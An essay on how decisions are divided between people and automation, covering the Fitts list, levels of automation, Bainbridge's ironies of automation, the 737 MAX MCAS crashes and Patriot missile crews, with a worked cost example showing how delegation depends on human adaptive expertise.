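# Deciding which decisions to give to machines, and the expertise that delegation depends on

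## How decisions are divided between people and machines

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks or decisions in a system go to people and which to machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have treated it as a subject of its own since 1951, when it came up in plans for air traffic control. It now comes up in hospitals, welfare offices, taxi fleets and software firms. The motive for handing work over has stayed much the same. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's *Automation* defines automation as whatever machines do for people more quickly, accurately or economically than people would themselves. Researchers have a persistent worry about cases that no routine covers. A person or machine has to recognise and handle these cases, and the more work an organisation hands over, the more its results may depend on that ability.

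Suppose an office uses software to match each supplier's bill against the order and the delivery note, while a clerk handles disputes. That split is a function allocation. If the manager then lets the software pay any matching bill under £500 without asking anyone, that is delegation, which means giving a machine authority to decide or act without a person deciding each case. An office can allocate work to software without delegating to it, for example by having the software do all the matching but pay nothing until the clerk clicks a button. Delegation goes further with an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little direction at each one, because no person decides the steps in between.

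### The Fitts list and three rules for dividing work

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control sponsored by a committee of the US National Research Council. One chapter contains eleven statements about what people or machines do better, which later writers nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki reprints all eleven in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). Six describe what people do better, including detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively (from examples to a general rule) and exercising judgement. The other five describe what machines do better, including responding quickly and forcefully to control signals, doing repetitive work, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

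Fitts and his co-authors hedged their list because they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. Its entries on machines have held up well, but several of its entries on people are out of date. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines above people in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to people. The survey measured only opinion, but on these points opinion probably matches what machines can do. Fitts and his co-authors also wrote that nobody had managed to build a machine capable of inductive reasoning, whereas machine learning now routinely infers general patterns from examples. It is harder to say whether people are still better at improvisation and judgement, partly because there is disagreement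 about how to measure them.

An engineer who treats the list as an instruction is using what Inagaki, following William Rouse's earlier classification, calls comparison allocation, which gives each function to the person or machine that does it better. Leftover allocation automates everything engineers can automate and leaves people the rest. Economic allocation uses the cheapest split, so a person keeps a task whenever automating it would cost more than paying someone to do it. In the bill-paying office, comparison allocation would leave disputes with the clerk because clerks handle them better. Leftover allocation would leave them with the clerk only until someone wrote software that could handle them, and economic allocation only while that software cost more than the clerk.

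None of the three works well as a procedure. Comparison needs data on how people and machines perform in the particular setting, which are rarely available. A person's advantage may also vanish after a long shift or under time pressure. The leftover and economic rules ignore the people involved, and Inagaki notes that operators may end up unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a function. The leftover rule is still the closest to what engineers do by default. Cummings (2014), drawing on experience of teaching engineers, writes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that their predominant view is to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers regard the human as a disturbance to design out of the system.

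All three rules also fix the split permanently, whereas pilots trade functions with the autopilot during a single flight. They usually steer and manage altitude themselves at take-off, may hand over altitude control in the climb, often hand over both functions in the cruise, and may take either back for the descent. A designer could not find an acceptable way to assign each function permanently to one side. Inagaki is interested in adaptive automation, where the split changes during operation according to set criteria such as the operator's workload.

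### Levels and stages of automation

Decisions can usually be automated in part, and in 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation. In the bill-paying office, the clerk would do everything at level 1. At level 2 the software lists every way of handling a bill (pay, query, reject, hold), at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. From level 5 up, the software can carry out its recommendation. At level 5 it does so only if the clerk approves, at level 6 it does so unless the clerk vetoes it within a set time, and at level 7 it acts immediately and then notifies the clerk. At level 8 it notifies the clerk only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the clerk altogether.

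A single number for a system's level of automation can't show that a machine gathers nearly all the information but takes none of the actions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and graded the automation of each separately. They also asked designers to judge an allocation first by its effect on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

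The collision-avoidance equipment on an airliner, TCAS, shows how the grades can differ.

- Gathering information: the equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and collects the replies by itself. The crew has no part in this, so the level is high.
- Analysing it: the equipment projects the flight paths forward and works out whether two aircraft will come too close. This level is high too.
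- Deciding: if a collision threatens and nobody has manoeuvred, the equipment selects a manoeuvre and a voice tells the pilots, for instance, to climb. They should start within five seconds. They may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong, and occasionally the equipment does issue advice that nobody needed, so Inagaki puts this stage at level 4.
- Acting: the pilots fly the climb, since the equipment in Inagaki's account has no connection to the controls. He files this under level 4 as well, though a stricter reader could call it level 1.

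Keeping the last stage manual also has risks. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning of high ground but left the speed brake extended from their earlier descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brake could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to think of a reason to apply full thrust and the brake together.

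The levels have lasted as a vocabulary, but they look much weaker as a basis for predicting how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and found only four whose participants were not students. In those four, together with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators, the degree of automation mostly bore no relation to performance, workload or awareness of the situation. The two strong correlations with routine performance were in opposite directions. Five experiments are too few to show that levels never matter in complex work, but they do show how little evidence supports the claim that levels predict anything there. Several airlines also wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic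 throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. Cummings is less critical of the scale. In her view, nobody intended it as a set of design criteria, and it gave engineers a language for arguing about designs.

### Approving each decision, or monitoring and intervening

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in determining who is in charge. If the clerk goes to lunch, the bill waits at level 5 but is paid at level 6. Up to level 5, a person approves each decision. From level 6, a machine does the work while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed, an arrangement called supervisory control. Both are forms of oversight, in which people or institutions monitor, check, correct and stop a machine's decisions, but they tend to fail in different ways.

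Approval fails when it becomes a habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clerk who has approved four hundred correct matches may approve the next one even though a delivery note on the desk contradicts it. The office is then operating close to level 7, although its official procedure is level 5.

Monitoring fails because people struggle to focus for more than 20 to 30 minutes, a limit reported in the vigilance research that Cummings cites. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells designers to give users an active role at any level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system passively. In its design standard, the FAA warns that less involvement may slow responses in an emergency and, over the long term, lead to the loss of relevant skills. This loss, called deskilling, happens when a machine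 takes over the work that kept a skill in practice. Fitts and his co-authors had already worried that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at the controls.

Many systems add escalation, in which the machine passes some cases to a person. This may relieve the boredom of monitoring, since the person can do other things until a case arrives. But the machine, rather than the person, then has to detect the bad cases, and any that it misclassifies as ordinary never reach anyone.

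### The criticism that machines do not simply substitute for people

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea behind the list, the rules and the levels that work can be divided into parts and assigned to people or machines. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a method that only lists who does what cannot capture its real effects. They want designers to ask how to make people and machines work well together.

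Suppose office software takes over 95 of every 100 bills. The clerk's job changes as well as shrinks. Only the odd bills now arrive, without the ordinary ones that used to teach the clerk what ordinary looks like, and for each odd bill the clerk also has to work out why the software stopped. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point about leftover tasks in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Cummings mentions, for a different purpose, a physical example of automation changing the work left to people. Driverless trucks in mines do the driving task better than people, but they follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts which human drivers find hard to cross, and engineers have to program some variation into the trucks' routes.

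Some critics object to comparing people with machines at all. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, traces back to Fitts a programme of training, design and automation whose aims included making people perform as reliably as the machines beside them. Hoffman and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, drew up an "Un-Fitts list" of what machines need people for, such as keeping them aligned with the context and stabilising them when the world changes. An older objection is that if someone can describe a task precisely enough to compare a person with a machine at it, then someone can build a machine to do it, so the comparison always leads to removing the person.

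The list has defenders, and they have a decent case. They read it as a general theory of what ends up automated, and it works well as one. Across aviation, robotics and driving, machines now do the routine work, while people still handle diagnosis, planning and the wider view. The list is also simple, whereas the finer-grained methods meant to replace it often need elaborate calculations, and researchers have tried many of them only in laboratories. Talk of partnership between people and machines does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. On the logical trap, defenders point out that the human half of the list is mostly abilities that nobody in 1951 could specify mechanically.

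They add that the 1951 report already contained the critics' best points. The report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and it favored active roles for people. de Winter and Hancock likewise conclude from a closer reading that the report anticipated some of the present-day views it supposedly conflicts with. This defends the report better than it defends the list, because the warnings are in the surrounding text, and an engineer who uses only the eleven statements will not see them. Fitts himself said in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The list seems to describe quite well which tasks go to machines, but to give no help in judging whether people can do the work that remains.

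### Two kinds of expertise

A distinction from developmental psychology helps explain what skills people need for that remaining work. Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (no connection with the engineer quoted above) studied how children with few explicit rules become competent through experience. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984), which shares its title with their better-known 1986 chapter, distinguishes two outcomes. Routine expertise is skill in carrying out known procedures quickly and accurately in familiar situations. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and work out a suitable response. The website Global Cognition describes adaptive experts as the experts among the experts, who solve problems by inventing new procedures where their colleagues rely on familiar ones.

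Routine and adaptive expertise are hard to tell apart on ordinary days. A clerk with either kind can clear a hundred bills before lunch without a mistake, but a clerk with adaptive expertise will also notice when a new supplier with a correct-looking order number is an old supplier billing twice. Long service does not guarantee adaptive expertise. Cummings argues that a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is less of an expert than one who has had to respond to many failures over the same period. Her example of adaptive expertise is the airliner that landed in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain had to choose between ditching and trying for a nearby airport, and he had no procedure to settle the choice. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers trimmed the plane and calculated the ideal glide speed, which pilots find difficult to hold by hand. Cummings treats the outcome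 as a joint achievement of the captain and the computers.

Machines already make many routine decisions. Their characteristic weakness is brittleness, a tendency to fail suddenly when conditions leave the range they were designed for. Cummings attributes the brittleness of optimisation software to the fact that it can consider only the variables its designers identified as critical and could quantify. A route planner with no information about an accident keeps recommending the blocked road, and its output may look no different from a good recommendation.

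The definition of adaptive expertise does not limit it to people. Software that holds back a bill because it resembles nothing in its records has detected an unfamiliar case, and the clerk then has to work out a response. Dividing the tasks this way does not establish how much of the detection a machine can do, or whether the clerk is still able to do the rest of the work.

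## The argument that delegation increases dependence on expertise

An organisation that hands routine work to a machine usually keeps some people for the cases the machine can't handle, and it tends to judge the change by the machine's average accuracy. The argument that this test is too narrow has five steps.

1. When an organisation delegates, machines take the routine cases.
2. The cases that remain are rare, unfamiliar and often urgent.
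3. Handling them well takes adaptive expertise.
4. Adaptive expertise fades without practice, and delegation removes much of the practice.
5. A decision to delegate must therefore count the supply of expertise as well as the machine's average accuracy.

This argument leaves plenty of room for delegation. An airline could accept every step and still give most of each flight to the autopilot, as long as it knew who would deal with the problems the autopilot couldn't handle and how those people would keep their skills. Some steps are better supported than others. Machines tend to take the routine cases because engineers know how to specify them. The claim that expertise fades without practice needs evidence, and a manual skill, such as landing in a crosswind, probably fades at a different speed from a mental one, such as working out why two instruments disagree.

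### Bainbridge on the work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial control rooms, already contains most of the argument. It begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. Such a designer ends up following the leftover rule, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned. Usually these are monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

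Taking over from a machine requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new level of output with very few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators the output swung back and forth around the target. The timing this requires deteriorates with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a novice. The veteran will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And they take over when something is already wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

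Mental skills have a similar problem. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that useful knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller doesn't have time to do so.

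Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer an impossible task when the computer was installed because human judgement is not good enough for the decision. Even if the person watching isn't bored, they have no good basis for rejecting what the computer decides. The computer also works too fast, and weighs too many variables, for anyone to check its reasoning as it goes.

She also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand, and she reports a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where managers would not take that idea seriously. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wants operators to learn general problem-solving strategies as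 well as set responses. The fifth step of the argument is very nearly her "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper is stronger as analysis than as evidence. Bainbridge draws on a modest number of studies and some anecdotes, and she often writes "may". Some of what she cites also counts against her argument. In one study, pilots using the autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response rather than human intervention. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

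People in aviation have made similar complaints. At an event reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member said that the industry expects crews to handle malfunctions by flying manually, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes "automation dependency", in which pilots feel fully confident only when using all of the automation. Such pilots are reluctant to switch any of it off, so they presumably get even less practice at flying manually. These accounts don't measure how much skill people lose, but researchers have since done so in medicine.

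### Brittleness and machines that mistake their situation

Bainbridge explains why the people left to work alongside automation may be unprepared. David Woods, a specialist in the safety of complex systems at Ohio State University, gives reasons to expect that they will always have something to do. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) notes that every system has finite resources and a variable environment, so it can cope with only a limited range of events. He calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when a surprise arrives at the boundary of that range.

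On this account, a better machine can handle a wider range of situations, but that range still has limits. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a household thermostat, which seems independent in a living room but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The paper adds that no person is competent in every situation either.

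An organisation can, to some extent, rehearse adaptive expertise in Woods's sense. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he recalls that NASA's mission control constantly practised handling anomalies in the Apollo era. The purpose was to get good at working together on events nobody had anticipated, rather than to learn the answer to one particular failure. Bainbridge recommended something similar for control rooms, but few organisations have NASA's budget for it.

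Crossing a boundary is most dangerous when the machine gives no sign of having done so. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) takes up an old warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine does the right thing for the situation its model represents, which may be quite wrong for the actual situation.

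Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too far. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. It could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the false readings lasted, and it moved the tail surface faster than the pilots could counter with their electric trim switches.

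Boeing's designers, not the crews, had delegated to MCAS, and before the first crash the pilots did not know that the software existed. Escalation could not have helped either, because the software detected nothing unusual. The case also exposes a gap in the five steps, which treat expertise as something people either have or lack, because even very skilled pilots need to know what systems they are dealing with.

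*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on that gap. On this view, the main job of human factors is to specify how the controls and displays convey what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and the flight still goes wrong. If that is right, better displays might improve safety more than additional training would. This view seems at least partly right about MCAS. But a display can show only what its designer thought to include, and someone still has to work out what an unfamiliar combination of indications means.

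### Rayo and colleagues on eighteen aviation events

Rayo and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They used process tracing, centred on the automated systems, to reconstruct each event in sequence. This showed how mismatches developed between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how any were resolved. Woods (2025) sets out the findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

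Automated systems sometimes interfered directly with flight crews who were trying to fix a deteriorating situation, by constraining or overruling them. The systems could also hide one another's faults. When one system compensated for a fault in another, the aircraft could drift into an unusual state that was harder to recover from by the time the crew had to act. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants, where an automatic controller can mask a developing failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

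The protective systems could also fail. A missed alert could delay the crew's diagnosis or lead them to the wrong one, and a false alert could prompt the wrong action. Connections between systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed local. When the automation was complicated enough, backups that engineers had designed as separate could share a hidden link and fail together.

Crews were central to resolving the trouble, which they did by reconfiguring the automation. A pilot might, for instance, disconnect one system while leaving the others running, or choose a simpler mode. This was hard under pressure. Crews could not always tell which system controlled which function, some changes of configuration were hidden or poorly signalled, and control sometimes returned to the pilots late and abruptly. Problems with the automation could also speed up events and leave crews less time for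 diagnosis.

Bainbridge worried mainly about operators losing the skills they had used before automation. But reconfiguring a suite of interacting systems is a newer skill, which pilots could not have learned by flying older aircraft by hand. If the eighteen events are representative, an airline that only schedules more manual flying would be training pilots for half of the problem.

These eighteen events may not be a fair guide, because all of them were abnormal. The study cannot show how often automation goes wrong or how many accidents it prevents. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA expects that new automation could reduce risk further, but will also bring new risks from complexity and change what pilots do and the qualifications they need. The re-analysis is good evidence of what crews have to do when automation goes wrong, but it offers little evidence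 on whether they would be better off with less automation.

### Expertise in people or in the machine

The five steps do not establish who must have the adaptive expertise. One interpretation is that people need it to handle whatever the machine cannot, while the machine does the ordinary work. Bradshaw and colleagues observed in 2013 that nearly all of the most challenging deployments of autonomous systems, including military drones, NASA's rovers and disaster inspection robots, had people in crucial roles that demanded expertise.

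If we take the expertise to be the machine's, the machine itself should recognise an unfamiliar case and respond suitably. Harel (2020) argues that engineers will never foresee every event an autonomous system meets, because people keep inventing things and systems operate in such varied places. Safety, cost or ethics often make it highly desirable for the system to handle a new case correctly the first time. A machine does not lose skills through lack of practice as a pilot does, so its owner has more reason to worry about whether it ever had the ability to handle such cases.

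The case for relying on machines' expertise comes partly from lost confidence in people's. Breaking Defense discusses a crash that killed 228 people, in which the automation worked as designed but the crew lost track of the situation. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told the outlet that it was unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99 per cent of the time "and then leap in", a demand that designers also made of Patriot missile crews. Igor Cherepinsky, an autonomy engineer, said that handing control to a person in an emergency was a crutch for programmers facing the limits of their AI.

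Invented figures for the bill-paying office show how much the choice matters. One bill in a hundred is novel, and missing it costs £1,000, perhaps because a new kind of fraud runs for months before anyone notices. An error on a routine bill costs £100. An expert clerk working alone gets 2% of routine bills wrong and misses 10% of novel ones. Routine errors therefore cost an average of 0.99 × 0.02 × £100 = £1.98 per bill, and missed novel bills cost 0.01 × 0.10 × £1,000 = £1.00, so the expected loss is £2.98 per bill.

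The office then buys software that gets only 0.5% of routine bills wrong and passes every novel bill to the clerk. Routine errors now cost £0.495 per bill, and novel bills add £10 multiplied by the share of them that nobody resolves.

| Arrangement | Novel bills missed | Expected loss per bill |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 10% | £2.98 |
| Software, with a clerk who resolves 90% of novel bills | 10% | £1.495 |
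| Software, with a clerk who resolves 50% of novel bills | 50% | £5.495 |
| Software that resolves 80% of novel bills, with a clerk who resolves half of the rest | 10% | £1.495 |

If the clerk stays as good as before, delegation halves the loss. If the clerk's success rate on novel bills falls to 50%, the office loses much more than it did without the software, even though the software makes a quarter as many errors as the clerk on 99% of the work. The office breaks even when that success rate is about 75%. Improving the software hardly helps, since perfect accuracy on routine bills would save only 50p, the same amount the office loses if the clerk's success rate on novel bills falls by five percentage points.

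The result of a trial also depends on when it is run. In the first months the clerk still has the old skills and the loss is £1.495, so a manager who evaluates the software then will see a success. If the clerk's success on novel bills fell by five points a year, after about three years the arrangement would be worse than the clerk working alone. Bainbridge raised this worry about automation that relies on skills people learned before it was introduced.

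In this example, delegation increases the office's dependence on the clerk only in the sense that novel bills account for a larger share of the loss, about two thirds instead of a third, even if the clerk's skill holds. In absolute terms the dependence is unchanged, because a one-point fall in the clerk's success on novel bills costs 10p per bill with or without the software. Delegation leaves the office worse off only if the clerk's skill fades or the software misses some of the bills it should pass on.

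Missed escalations are costly. If the software recognised only 80% of the novel bills and paid the rest as routine, a clerk who still resolved 90% of the bills passed on would catch 72% of all the novel bills. The expected loss would be £3.295, again higher than with the clerk alone. Formal rules exist for deciding which individual cases a machine should pass on, but they need some signal that a case is unusual, and the MCAS software had no such signal.

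In the table's last row, the machine has most of the adaptive expertise. The software resolves 80% of the novel bills, the weaker clerk resolves half of the remaining 20%, and the loss returns to £1.495. The office depends much less on the clerk, since a one-point fall in the clerk's success rate costs 2p per bill instead of 10p. This calculation assumes that the bills the software fails to resolve are no harder for the clerk than other novel bills.

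That assumption is doubtful for several reasons. Some novel bills are harder than others, and both the clerk and the software are likely to get the harder ones wrong. They may also rely on the same records, so that one false entry misleads them both, much as the backups in the aviation events shared hidden links. And if the clerk sees the software's verdict first, automation bias may lead the clerk to accept the software's error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display might help a clerk with the weak form but would probably do little for the strong form.

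If the clerk can resolve none of the bills that the software fails to resolve, the loss is £2.495, which is still better than the clerk alone, provided the 80% is accurate. Without the clerk's help, the software would have to resolve at least 75% of novel bills to break even, and it is hard to know whether it does, because testers can only try it on cases they have thought of. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, quotes a warning from Woods that engineers can now demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions, which leaves a gap between the demonstration and real use.

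### Whether human backstops add much

The human reading assumes that adding a person improves the machine's results. The largest body of evidence on this, at least up to 2023, is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

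This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that adding a human check to an accurate machine can only help. In the office, a clerk who reviewed every routine payment would probably overrule the software wrongly more often than rightly, because the clerk's error rate is four times as high as the software's.

The pooled results are weaker evidence against escalation, in which the software passes only a few bills to a person. In nearly all of the experiments, a person received the machine's output and then made the final decision, which is closer to approving every bill. Combining people with AI also brought gains where the people outperformed the AI alone, and losses where the AI was better. An office would therefore do well to keep the clerk away from routine bills and send over the novel ones, provided the clerk really is better at those. But the experiments did not follow people over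 the years in which their skill might fade, so they don't show how long the clerk would stay better.

The experiments also used systems that are now several generations old, and the pattern may have changed as AI has become more capable. A later study that Woods describes in his 2025 slides found that AI assistance helped or harmed people's performance depending on the difficulty of the problem, and that adding an explanation of the AI's output did not improve the joint result. This is fairly consistent with the earlier results. An average across easy and hard problems can hide the cases where the person matters most.

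A separate doubt about the fourth step is that delegation, while it takes away routine practice, can concentrate the unusual cases. Suppose ten clerks each handled 10,000 bills a year and each met about two novel ones a week. If software takes the routine bills and one specialist receives all the novel ones, that specialist sees about four every working day. The specialist could well become better at unfamiliar cases than any of the clerks had been, though with less sense of what an ordinary bill looks like. Whether expertise fades therefore depends on how an organisation arranges the leftover work as well as on how much of it there is. Pilots and plant operators are harder to help this way, because nobody can send all the emergencies to the same crew.

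### Whether better machines shrink the residue

Novel cases may become too few to worry about, and lists of them can date quickly. In his chapter, Schraagen argued that fully autonomous technology might never materialise. He used self-driving cars as an analogy, and cited broken traffic lights and pigeons on the road among the situations they could not handle. Companies now carry paying passengers in driverless taxis, so it is risky to assume that a particular edge case will always be beyond machines.

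The office figures support the objection up to a point. If better software reduced novel bills from 1% to 0.2% of the total, the expected loss per bill with the weaker clerk, who resolves only half of the novel ones, would fall from £5.495 to about £1.50. The expert alone would then lose about £2.20 per bill. Delegation would be cheaper even if the clerk resolved as few as 15% of the novel bills, so the office could reasonably stop worrying about the clerk's training.

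Harel and Woods reply that the residue shrinks but doesn't vanish, because the world keeps changing and every system keeps some boundary. That is probably true, but the residue could still become too small to matter. Its importance depends on how often novel cases occur multiplied by what each one costs, and organisations tend to raise that cost by giving a machine larger decisions when it improves. If the manager responded to the better software by letting it pay much bigger bills, so that a missed case cost £5,000 instead of £1,000, the expected loss with the weaker clerk would be back at about £5.50, and the clerk would have only a fifth as many novel bills to practise on.

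## Missile defence: the Patriot system and its crews

Crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, routinely deal with enemy missiles. They have also had to deal with friendly aircraft that look like missiles on the screen, an unfamiliar case that can lead to serious mistakes. A Patriot unit has a radar, launchers and a control van. Its computer follows each object in the air as a "track" and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, while a small crew in the van watches the results.

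The crew can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a person authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. The difference corresponds to the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the person may have a minute or less to veto a launch. In either mode, someone can also abort a missile in flight.

Much of the public account of how the Army chose between the modes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls warning the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without success, so he is not a neutral source. But British investigators and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, independently reached similar conclusions on several points.

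### A firing logic designed for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space.

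A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that interceptors always hit, that letting a hostile missile through does harm H, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft does harm F. If p is the probability that a track is hostile, the expected harm is pH from holding fire and (1 − p)F from firing, so firing is better when p is greater than F/(F + H). That threshold is 50% if H and F are equal, but only about 0.1% if the missile carries a nuclear warhead and H is a thousand times F.

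Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles. A track that looks hostile is therefore less likely to be hostile, and if it is a missile, it is usually less destructive. In these conditions, Patriot's logic could not reliably handle ambiguous tracks. In automatic mode, the crew could also do little to influence an engagement except halt it. According to Hawley, Patriot had this mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode.

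### The Army's reliance on automatic mode after 1991

Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because these interceptions were too fast and complicated for a person to control directly. Critics later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was nevertheless impressed and decided to keep using automatic mode. It later used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

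The need for speed justified delegating the interception of ballistic missiles to a computer, but it did not justify cutting training, since people still had to notice when the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already revealed such mistakes. Developers looked for technical fixes, but the crews' training and procedures did not cover the problem. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for misclassified tracks, and nobody tested whether they could. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in a branch whose culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

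Hawley traces this to 25 years of gradual change rather than one bad decision. As engineers added automated features to Patriot, the crew's job shifted from operating the system to supervising it, while training stayed much as it was. He also criticises his own profession, the Army's human-performance specialists, for continuing to assess displays and controls as if Patriot were still a manual system. When tests showed deeper problems, people on the programme often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and the Army never dealt with most of them.

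### The loss of the Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence of events.

1. Before the flight, ground crew checked the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query with a code marking the aircraft as friendly. It passed. Its power supply probably failed afterwards, in a way that gave the aircrew no warning.
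2. The Patriot battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had no codes loaded for one of the two types of IFF query that might have identified the Tornado.
3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. These criteria were very broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.
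4. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer.
5. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

On this account, a person decided to fire, so the failure was in approval rather than monitoring. The Army had trained the crew to trust the system and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the crew did look for contrary evidence. The check they used depended on equipment that had failed without anyone knowing.

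Sources disagree on how much time the crew had to decide. The Ministry's figure is a minute, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at under ten seconds. An expert crew might have doubted the symbol and waited if they had a minute, but even experts could have done little in ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable because its inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, though the two figures may also be measured from different starting points.

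### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. Returning a launcher to ready became, in effect, the decision to fire, although the word "ready" suggests only preparation.

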